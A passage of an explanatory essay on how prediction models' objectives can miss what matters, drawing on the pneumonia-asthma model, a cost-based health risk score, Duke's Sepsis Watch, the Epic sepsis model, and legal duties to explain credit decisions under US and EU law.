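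$$\underbrace{0.90 \times 0.05}_{\text{intensive care}} + \underbrace{0.10 \times 0.30}_{\text{no intensive care}} = 0.075$$

If 10 percent of all pneumonia patients die but only 7.5 percent of those with asthma do, asthma patients appear safer than average. A model that puts their risk at 7.5 percent is correct about the records, and more records from the same hospitals would only confirm that estimate.

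If the 10 patients who went without intensive care were otherwise like the 90 who got it, the risk of death without it is 30 percent, and denying it to all 100 would lead to about 30 deaths, compared with seven or eight under usual care. If those 10 were on an ordinary ward, sending everyone home could lead to even more deaths.

The assumption may well be false, because doctors choose whom to treat. If they sent the sickest patients to intensive care, more than 30 percent of the 90 would have died without it. If the 10 were too frail for intensive care to help them, the 30 percent rate would be too high for the rest. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong for asthma patients to be safer than average without intensive care. Three of the 10 untreated patients die, so fewer than seven of the 90 would have to die without treatment, or less than 7.8 percent. (The 10 percent average also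 reflects whatever care those patients received, so a full comparison would have to adjust it too.)

Caruana and colleagues' dataset has 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure and X-ray findings, and none records treatment. The account of intensive care is plausible, but the dataset could not confirm it, and no learning algorithm could have separated the two kinds of risk using these data.

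### What editing the model can fix

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died. The model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient, along with contributions from a few pairs of facts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

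Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and *β*₀ is a baseline. Each *f* is a graph a doctor can read, such as a curve showing how risk rises with age. On the accuracy measure described above, the model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is much harder to read. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model nearly matched it.

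The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, though they say this needs investigation. If so, the original researchers had good reason to worry about what else the networks had learned.

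The graphs also showed an oddity in the data that no accuracy score would have revealed. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently treated all heart rates in that range as normal and entered zero.

A developer can set the asthma contribution to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either change affects only the asthma term and leaves the objective as it was, so the rest of the model still predicts deaths under usual care. Redrawing the graph also requires someone to decide how much asthma raises the risk, which cannot be estimated from the data.

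Doctors can only correct errors they notice. They will notice a graph that slopes the wrong way, but probably not one that slopes the right way by too little. Suppose that 24 percent of patients with a certain heart condition would die without intensive care, that 12 percent die under usual care, and that the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 percent. The graph shows that the condition raises risk above the 10 percent average, as doctors would expect, so nobody changes it. But the model predicts a risk of 12 percent, which is below the hospital's threshold, so it recommends sending these patients home.

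Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining could also shift the problem to other inputs. Asthma patients often wheeze, and wheezing is one of the other 45 inputs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the graphs of correlated inputs. A rule forbidding the model from lowering anyone's predicted risk because of asthma would have limits similar to those of editing by hand.

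Reading every graph becomes impractical in larger models. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient, and it had more than 4,000 graphs. They suggest sorting the graphs by importance, but a pattern that endangers a small group may have little effect on the overall score and so end up far down the list. Sorting by the largest effect a graph has on any single patient, one of the measures they suggest, would make such patterns easier to find.

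Repairing the objective would mean predicting what happens to patients under a specified treatment. Developers would need either records of who received which treatment, along with a defensible assumption about why, or a trial that assigns treatment at random. Caruana and colleagues point out that such a trial would usually be unethical.

### Cost in place of illness

In the second case, researchers found the problem by comparing a model's scores with patients' health. American health systems use such scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one commercial model at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The hospital automatically selected patients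 whose scores were in the top 3 percent for its programme, and asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

The developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. It did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs. Anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found it fair. But at the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

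Cost was used as a proxy label for illness, but it understated how ill Black patients were because they received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons such as poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. They write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the bias.

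To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only what the models predicted. They then looked at the top 3 percent of patients according to each model:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
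| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group accounted for less of the spending. This matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money, so someone has to decide how much weight to give savings relative to the programme's other aims.

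The paper also reports a much larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, which comes from a simulation of the original model rather than from relabelling. In the simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They used patients' actual health in the year the model was predicting, which would not be available when a model makes its predictions.

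The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and Obermeyer and colleagues then changed only the label, using one that combined health with cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to develop the new label further and use it in a later version of the product. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the research, Obermeyer and colleagues also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms.

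Doctors' judgement had not made up for the fault. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors saw information about one patient at a time, which would make a pattern across thousands hard to notice.

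An explanation of individual scores would probably not have revealed the problem either. It might have listed a patient's past costs, diagnoses and medicines, which all sound like sensible reasons for extra care. The useful fact was that the model predicted cost, which a developer could disclose in a sentence without explaining how the model worked. Even then, someone had to suspect that the relationship between cost and illness differed by race and have the health records to check.

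The new label is still incomplete. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of chronic conditions can also understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at test results, which showed that Black patients also had worse diabetes and higher blood pressure at the same score. The programme should go to the people it would help most, and identifying them is a harder problem. The health systems assume that they are the people with the greatest needs. But as with the pneumonia patients, who would benefit most depends on the effect of treatment, which neither costs nor diagnoses measure.

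### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a sepsis warning system, in November 2018 without trying to make its model interpretable. The developers trained a neural network on 42,000 hospital stays to estimate every hour whether a patient would meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the scores on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about patients at high risk, and the doctor decides whether to treat them.

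Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), who helped build and evaluate the system, give several reasons in *The Human Body is a Black Box* for not making explanation a priority. Experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and regulations encourage the same treatment whatever caused the sepsis. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, as long as they know how often the results are wrong. This comparison is fair only if someone keeps checking the model as regulators check the tests.

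The team did a lot of that kind of checking. It trained the model on Duke's own patients, compared it there with methods that other hospitals used, and ran it for three months before launch without using it in patients' care. Doctors and nurses reviewed patients' charts to help choose the threshold for a high-risk alert. At that threshold, only about one alert in five was correct. An earlier system's pop-ups had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 percent of them, so Sendak and colleagues had a nurse screen the new alerts.

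Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based partly on drug labels. It gave the model's accuracy, said that the model could not provide reasons for a high score, and warned against using it in intensive care without further tests. A committee of hospital leaders met every month to hear staff concerns. Before launch, the clinical team had set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

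Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight of the nurses a few months after the launch. Doctors still sometimes asked the nurses why the system rated a patient as high-risk when the patient did not look septic, and the nurses couldn't tell them. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the system, so the group may have viewed it more favourably than the staff as a whole.

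Part of the answer was that the system was supposed to identify patients before they looked ill, which one nurse said people failed to grasp. Better training could clear this up. Several doctors also wanted to know how well the system was doing and which cases it had caught that they had missed. These were requests for evidence, and the doctors thought such feedback would increase their trust. The nurses already received data on the programme's success, and they trusted the system more. But they also used it directly and had seen its predictions come true, so the data may not have been the main reason.

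Judging by one complaint, the training objective probably left out whether a call would tell the doctor anything new. A doctor noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to trigger a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. By then the doctor had already considered infection and decided not to start the full treatment for sepsis. Another doctor complained that the calls interrupted work without adding any information.

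The training objective rewards a correct warning whether or not the doctor already suspects sepsis, so a model can improve its score by learning which tests doctors order when they are worried. The doctors needed warnings about patients they would otherwise have missed, which a high score does not guarantee. It is uncertain whether blood cultures had this effect, since the doctor was guessing from experience. Developers could check by counting how many correct alerts came before the doctor had ordered any test for infection. Sendak and colleagues found that the model often detected sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis in past cases, so at least some of its warnings could have been useful.

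The team changed the workflow around the model. Nurses no longer had to call about patients whose doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. The new version of the tablet app gave nurses more room for comments and made graphs of risk over time less prominent. Nurses had also begun reading a patient's chart before each call so they could discuss symptoms and test results with the doctor. These discussions gave doctors reasons to consider sepsis, although they did not explain the model's score. Sendak and colleagues accept that clinical decisions need reasons even if a model's output does not.

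### Later evidence on sepsis warnings

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says that Duke has doubled its compliance with a federal checklist for treating sepsis within three hours. HIMSS, a health-technology organisation whose standards Duke was following, reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 31 percent. Both have an interest in the project's success, and comparing death rates before and after cannot separate the model's effect from other changes in care. The rate could also fall if doctors began to diagnose milder cases as sepsis.

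The checklist could also be an unreliable proxy for patient outcomes. Sendak and colleagues made compliance their main aim because evidence had linked it to better outcomes. But CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes later research raising doubts about whether compliance lowers mortality. A hospital could meet its compliance target and still save fewer lives than it expected. The system's registered study would be better evidence if it reported deaths as well as compliance. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019.

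Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later tested the model on patients at another hospital system, the community health system Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The dataset covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review from the same year. Many clinicians want this kind of local evidence before they trust a tool, but it does not show whether staff at Summa would also want explanations, or whether explanations would help them treat patients.

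Evidence on other sepsis models is a little stronger. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compares two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different neural network. In-hospital mortality from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with the treatment checklist rose by 5 points. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), which describes the trial, found that only three of the 11 studies it reviewed measured what happened after hospitals started using an alert.

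The evidence on deaths remains open to doubt. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, notes that it comes from studies without random assignment. In one of them, mortality was 18.7 percent lower in relative terms among patients whose medical teams confirmed an alert within three hours. Those teams may have worked on better-staffed shifts or had patients who were more obviously ill. The studies mentioned here all measured the effect of an alert or of a quick response to it. A hospital could test Sendak and colleagues' position by giving some departments the alert alone and others the same alert with an explanation, then comparing how often doctors treated the right patients.

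### What would have revealed each omission

None of the three cases fully fits Lipton's argument. The pneumonia researchers asked for a readable model after they had found the asthma rule, although reading a later model exposed two more suspicious patterns. Obermeyer and colleagues did not start from a request for explanation. Doctors at Duke did ask why, but complaints about unhelpful calls revealed the most likely omission. An interviewer who asked those doctors what prompted their questions might have found that the questions and the complaints were connected.

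The cases also needed different kinds of investigation:

| What the objective left out | Would reading the model reveal it? | Would comparing predictions with records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | Yes, if the effect is large enough to look wrong | No, if the records contain only deaths under usual care |
| Illness, as distinct from cost | Probably not, unless the reader questions the label | Yes, if the records include health as well as cost |
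| Warnings that doctors don't already have | Perhaps, if tests ordered by doctors have a large effect | Yes, if the records show when doctors first suspected sepsis |

An audit like Obermeyer and colleagues' would have missed the asthma problem, because predicted deaths among asthma patients would have matched actual deaths. Reading the cost model as Caruana and colleagues read theirs would probably not have helped either, since it makes sense that people with expensive illnesses will have high costs next year.

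We cannot tell from these cases how often a request for explanation reveals a missing objective. They are well known because someone found a fault or wrote in detail about a launch, and hospitals have little reason to report the many times a doctor asked why, got an answer and went back to work.

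## Legal duties to explain and the aims behind them

Legislators and judges often state the purpose of a legal duty to explain because they have to justify the burden it imposes, whereas a doctor who asks why a patient has a high score rarely writes down what the answer is for. A developer can ask which of these legal purposes a test could measure. Credit is a good place to try this, since American and European law both give people a right to reasons when a lender turns them down.

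### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A 1976 amendment also gave people who are refused credit a right to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*. Lenders call the letter that gives these reasons an adverse-action notice.

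A Senate committee gave three purposes for this duty in its report on the 1976 amendments. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn where their credit falls short, and they get a chance to correct any wrong information the lender relied on. The first purpose might be achieved even if no applicant read the notices, but the other two depend on what the notices contain.

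A lender's explanation may not contain much. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. If the lender uses a scoring system that adds up points, it can choose the principal reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and then name the factors with the largest shortfalls.

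In this invented example, the pass mark is 120 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 30 | 135 | 45 |

If the lender names two reasons, the first comparison gives time in the job and debt, while the second gives debt and payment history. Suppose the lender's file shows three months in the job instead of the correct three years, which would earn 40 points. The applicant should have passed with exactly 120 points. Only the first notice lists time in the job, the factor with the mistake, although the interpretation allows both methods.

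In a more complex model, the factors' contributions may be harder to separate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but that did not repeal the Act or the regulation it interpreted, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons.

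### Discriminatory effects after July 2026

How far the law discourages discrimination depends on what counts as discrimination. For decades, Regulation B included an effects test, also known as disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if it could not justify a practice that had a discriminatory effect (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

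On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed this test. The agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, adds that ECOA "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July. Its other changes concern special lending programmes and discouraging people from applying, so the duty to give reasons remains.

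Two lawsuits challenge the revised rule. The plaintiffs in the first include two nonprofits, a statistical-analysis firm and a software developer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). For now, lenders have to follow the revised rule.

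Under the old test, a gap in refusal rates between groups could lead to a legal case in which the lender had to defend its practice, so developers had a legal reason to measure such gaps. The CFPB now reads the Act as forbidding only intentional discrimination. An error rate does not measure intent, though an unexplained gap might be evidence of it. Applicants have the same interest in equal treatment as before July, so a developer who takes objectives only from current regulations could leave out equal treatment.

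### What the Court of Justice required

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has consented. When the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can contest it, express a view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

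Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that it does, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone operator had refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

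An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the two sides kept arguing about what it had to provide. An expert appointed in a later case thought that CK should receive the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the explanation.

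In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so it cannot substitute a tidier account of some other calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. A developer can test this by changing an input and running the model again.

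Companies cannot refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This also gives someone with the necessary expertise a chance to compare the explanation with the model, which CK could hardly do alone.

The CJEU also said that the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to let the person express a view and contest the decision. The court placed checking the accuracy of the data under the broader right to see one's data, rather than the right to an explanation. The broader right also lets people check that the company is using their data lawfully. For the applicant with the wrong job record, a copy of the file would be more useful than an account of the scoring. In the United States, another law gives people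 a free copy of their credit report after a refusal that relied on it.

The lender and the company that calculates the score are often different. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the judges held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that ruling, each company might have told the applicant to ask the other for an explanation.

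The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask a lender for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if the decision was not fully automated. They can also express their view and request a review, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*.

### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision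 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties are in Chapter III. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or give it a new date. Read on its own, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives the same date.

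Other parts of the amended Act may leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet. Article 111 is a bigger obstacle, because it exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin from everything but the Act's bans on certain practices, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption seems to cover every lending model now in use, so a bank that kept its model unchanged might avoid Article 86 for years. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

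A court could disagree, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the amendment's main stated reason for exempting older systems is to let companies keep selling them without new requirements or certification. Judges might hesitate to read such an exemption as suspending a right that belongs to the people affected. The wording of Article 111 favours the narrower reading, but the amended Act does not address the question directly.

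Even once Article 86 clearly applies, it will probably add little for someone refused a loan, because it covers only what other EU law does not already provide. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. Article 86 may matter more in hiring, where the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not apply because a manager often makes the final decision after seeing a model's ranking.

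The European consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to help people complain. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that people's other rights often determine what they need to see. A right to correction requires seeing errors, for example, and a right against discrimination requires seeing which factors a decision used. This works well for errors, but a list of factors is often not enough to detect discrimination, because a model that never uses race can still make far more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

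### Why the lender uses that rule

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that a person can understand a decision rule perfectly and still be unable to tell whether it is justified. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they can see them, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but do not understand why the patterns behind them should hold. Explanations of a model mainly help with inscrutability.

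The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the real reason for refusing a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repayment. Such a notice is clear and accurate, but it gives the applicant no way to judge whether the lender should use that factor.

Selbst and Barocas point out that people tend to bridge this gap with intuition. Intuition worked for the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, but it can also lead people to reject a sound rule because it seems strange or accept a faulty one because it seems plausible. They might have made the second mistake with the hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness.

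Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used, what alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choices. If the hospital programme's developers had written "we predict cost because the records are easy to get", an auditor would have known to examine that choice. But companies that expect lawsuits may write these records defensively, and developers cannot record an assumption they never noticed making. A record for the pneumonia model could have listed all 46 inputs without anyone realising that treatment was missing.

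The AI Act will require something close to this. Under Annex IV, developers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is designed to optimise. Applicants do not receive this file, but regulators can demand it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the regulators. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirement for Annex III systems to December 2027. In the United States, Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, which sometimes made lenders justify a practice. Both changes weaken the kind of accountability that Selbst and Barocas consider most useful, but leave the duties to explain individual decisions largely in place.

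### One refused loan

The applicant with 90 points would normally deal with only one of these legal systems, but the systems' aims overlap enough to list together. The third column is a judgement about where a lender could check whether it is meeting each aim.

| Aim | Where it comes from | Where to measure it | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage discrimination | ECOA | In the model | Compare refusals and mistakes by group |
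| Show applicants where they fall short | ECOA | In the model | Check whether fixing the stated problem would change the result |
| Correct wrong information | ECOA, GDPR | In the process | Count the share of errors corrected |
| Let people check that the use of their data is lawful | GDPR | In the process | Audit the data used and answer access requests |
| Let people express a view and contest the decision | GDPR, Directive 2023/2225 | Owed regardless of any score | Provide a person who can change the decision |
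| Tell people what part the AI system played | AI Act, Article 86 | Owed regardless of any score | Tell them |

Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a year, 15,000 from the ethnic majority and 5,000 from a minority. It refuses 3,000 of the majority applicants (20 percent) and 1,600 of the minority applicants (32 percent). These rates do not show how many refusals were mistakes, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could find out by lending to 100 people from each group, chosen at random from those it would otherwise refuse. If 80 of the majority applicants and 92 of the minority applicants repay, the model is probably refusing a larger share of good borrowers from the minority. The developers could then investigate why, and perhaps retrain the model with a fairness constraint.

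The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking about race, so they often have to estimate it. The EU amendment allows developers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this permission now extends beyond high-risk systems but does not require anyone to test for bias.

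The second aim is easier to test. If the notice names debt, developers can rerun the model with a lower debt for the applicant and see whether the decision changes. The applicant is 30 points short, so the score for debt would have to rise from 20 to 50. If no realistic repayment could achieve that, debt may be a true reason for the refusal, but naming it is poor advice. The lender could report how often its notices name something that would have changed the decision.

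Errors should be counted across all refusals, including those nobody appealed. Suppose the lender checks a random sample of 500 refused files and finds that 50 contain a mistake serious enough to have changed the decision, which suggests about 460 such mistakes among all 4,600 refusals. Of the 200 people who appealed, 120 had a serious mistake in their file, and the lender corrected 90 of them. It could report that it corrects 75 percent of serious errors on appeal, but it has corrected only about 20 percent of all the serious errors it made. Most of the rest remain because the people affected never appealed, perhaps because their notices named a different factor. A notice that said "our records show three months in your current job" would let the applicant spot the mistake immediately.

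Suppose the applicant really has been in the job for three months, the model treats both groups equally well and an appeal would fail. An American lender must still give its principal reasons. In the EU, the applicant can still ask for an explanation, express a view and have a person reconsider the decision. The lender can check whether it is meeting its obligations by counting how many people receive an answer and measuring how long it takes. But a more accurate model would not reduce its obligations to this applicant, for the reasons philosophers give for procedural claims. The lender needs staff who can read the file, listen to the applicant and overrule the model.

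## How to turn a missing objective into a test

Suppose a lender suspects that its model refuses too many good borrowers from a minority group. Before it can test this, the lender has to decide which borrowers to count, how to measure mistaken refusals and how large a difference it would accept. These decisions define an *evaluation target*, a measured property with a threshold that a model must meet before or during use.

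### From a diagnosis to a target

In the invented example, the night nurse's complaint about repeated alerts has already led to a target of this kind. A new version of the tool may raise at most 112 false alerts in four weeks and must catch at least 36 of the 40 patients who get worse.

The first step is to name the property, the population and the measure. For the ward, the property is catching deterioration, the population is patients on the surgical ward at night, and the measure is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool raised an alert beforehand. If the hospital later moves the tool to the children's ward, the old result won't show whether it catches deterioration there.

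Someone then has to set the threshold, preferably before seeing any results. Developers shouldn't do this alone, since they know which numbers their model can reach. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, suggests asking what happens when a model is wrong and who bears the consequences. Those who bear them have a good claim to help set the threshold. On the ward, they are the nurses, who lose time to false alerts, and the patients, whom the ward manager and senior doctor did not consult.

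The third step is to specify the data, including how much the test needs. Forty deteriorating patients are too few, because a tool that truly catches 90 percent of such patients would still have more than a one-in-three chance of catching fewer than 36 of the 40. To measure the rate to within about three percentage points, the developers would need around 385 such patients, or nearly nine months of records.

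Finally, the target should include a plan for what happens if the model fails. The ward might keep the old version and give the developers eight weeks to fix the new one. If nobody decides this in advance, people who have already paid for a model will be tempted to lower the threshold.

### Wording the requirement

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) screened 70 papers, interviewed three developers and surveyed 20 practitioners, then chose ten properties that a good requirement for explanations should have. It should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, objective and complete, define its terms, and cover only one thing. Each property comes with an instruction for writing requirements. For example, a complete requirement must state the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome.

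They also built a drafting tool around GPT-4o-mini, an older small language model. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, and their average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25. Practice may explain some of the drop, since everyone wrote by hand first. Eighteen developers compared the results and found no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how easy they would be to implement.

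The survey participants often put correctness among their top five properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge it from the text alone. A requirement can therefore follow all ten instructions and still specify the wrong thing. One of the tool's lowest-rated requirements was for "error-free quantity information for juices" in a shopping list, which is a request to fix a bug. The guideline classifies such cases as *system adaptation*, in which developers change the system so that people no longer need the explanation.

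For the night ward, a requirement for an explanation might be: "When the tool raises an alert, the screen shows the nurse the three readings that raised the patient's risk most." A tester could check this by opening a few alerts. A requirement for the missing objective might be: "Over four weeks of nights on the surgical ward, the tool raises at most 112 false alerts and catches at least 90 percent of patients who deteriorate." To check this, the tester would need months of records, an agreed definition of deterioration and an allowance for chance.

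The instruction to cover only one thing also needs care here. If the developers split the second requirement in two, a tool that never raised an alert would meet the limit on false alerts, and a tool that raised an alert for everybody would catch every patient. The same version of the tool, at the same setting, has to meet both parts.

*In Terms of Explainability* includes a goal in its definition of an explanation. For a smart coffee machine, that goal could be to reduce delays. A requirement for a missing objective starts from the goal, without assuming that an explanation would help achieve it.

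### Robustness and the Epic Sepsis Model

For robustness, a simple measure is a model's performance at the worst of several sites that played no part in its training:

$$\text{worst-site performance} = \min(\text{score at site } 1, \dots, \text{score at site } k)$$

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's studies at three sites, the model's ranking score, the same measure as for the pneumonia models, was between 0.76 and 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model scored 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays there. It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled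 three outside studies and reported a score of 0.65.

Some of the drop may come from a difference in how sepsis was labeled. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A robustness test should use the same definition at every site, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of a new site from the effect of a new label.

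Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It scored 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and beat the first version at every site. The model would meet a target of at least 0.85 on average, but not a target of at least 0.85 at every site, because it scored 0.82 at Michigan.

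Each of these sites had tuned the model on its own past patients, so they were not strictly unseen. Staff could also see the alerts, which may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis includes both, so the alerts could make the model's predictions look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

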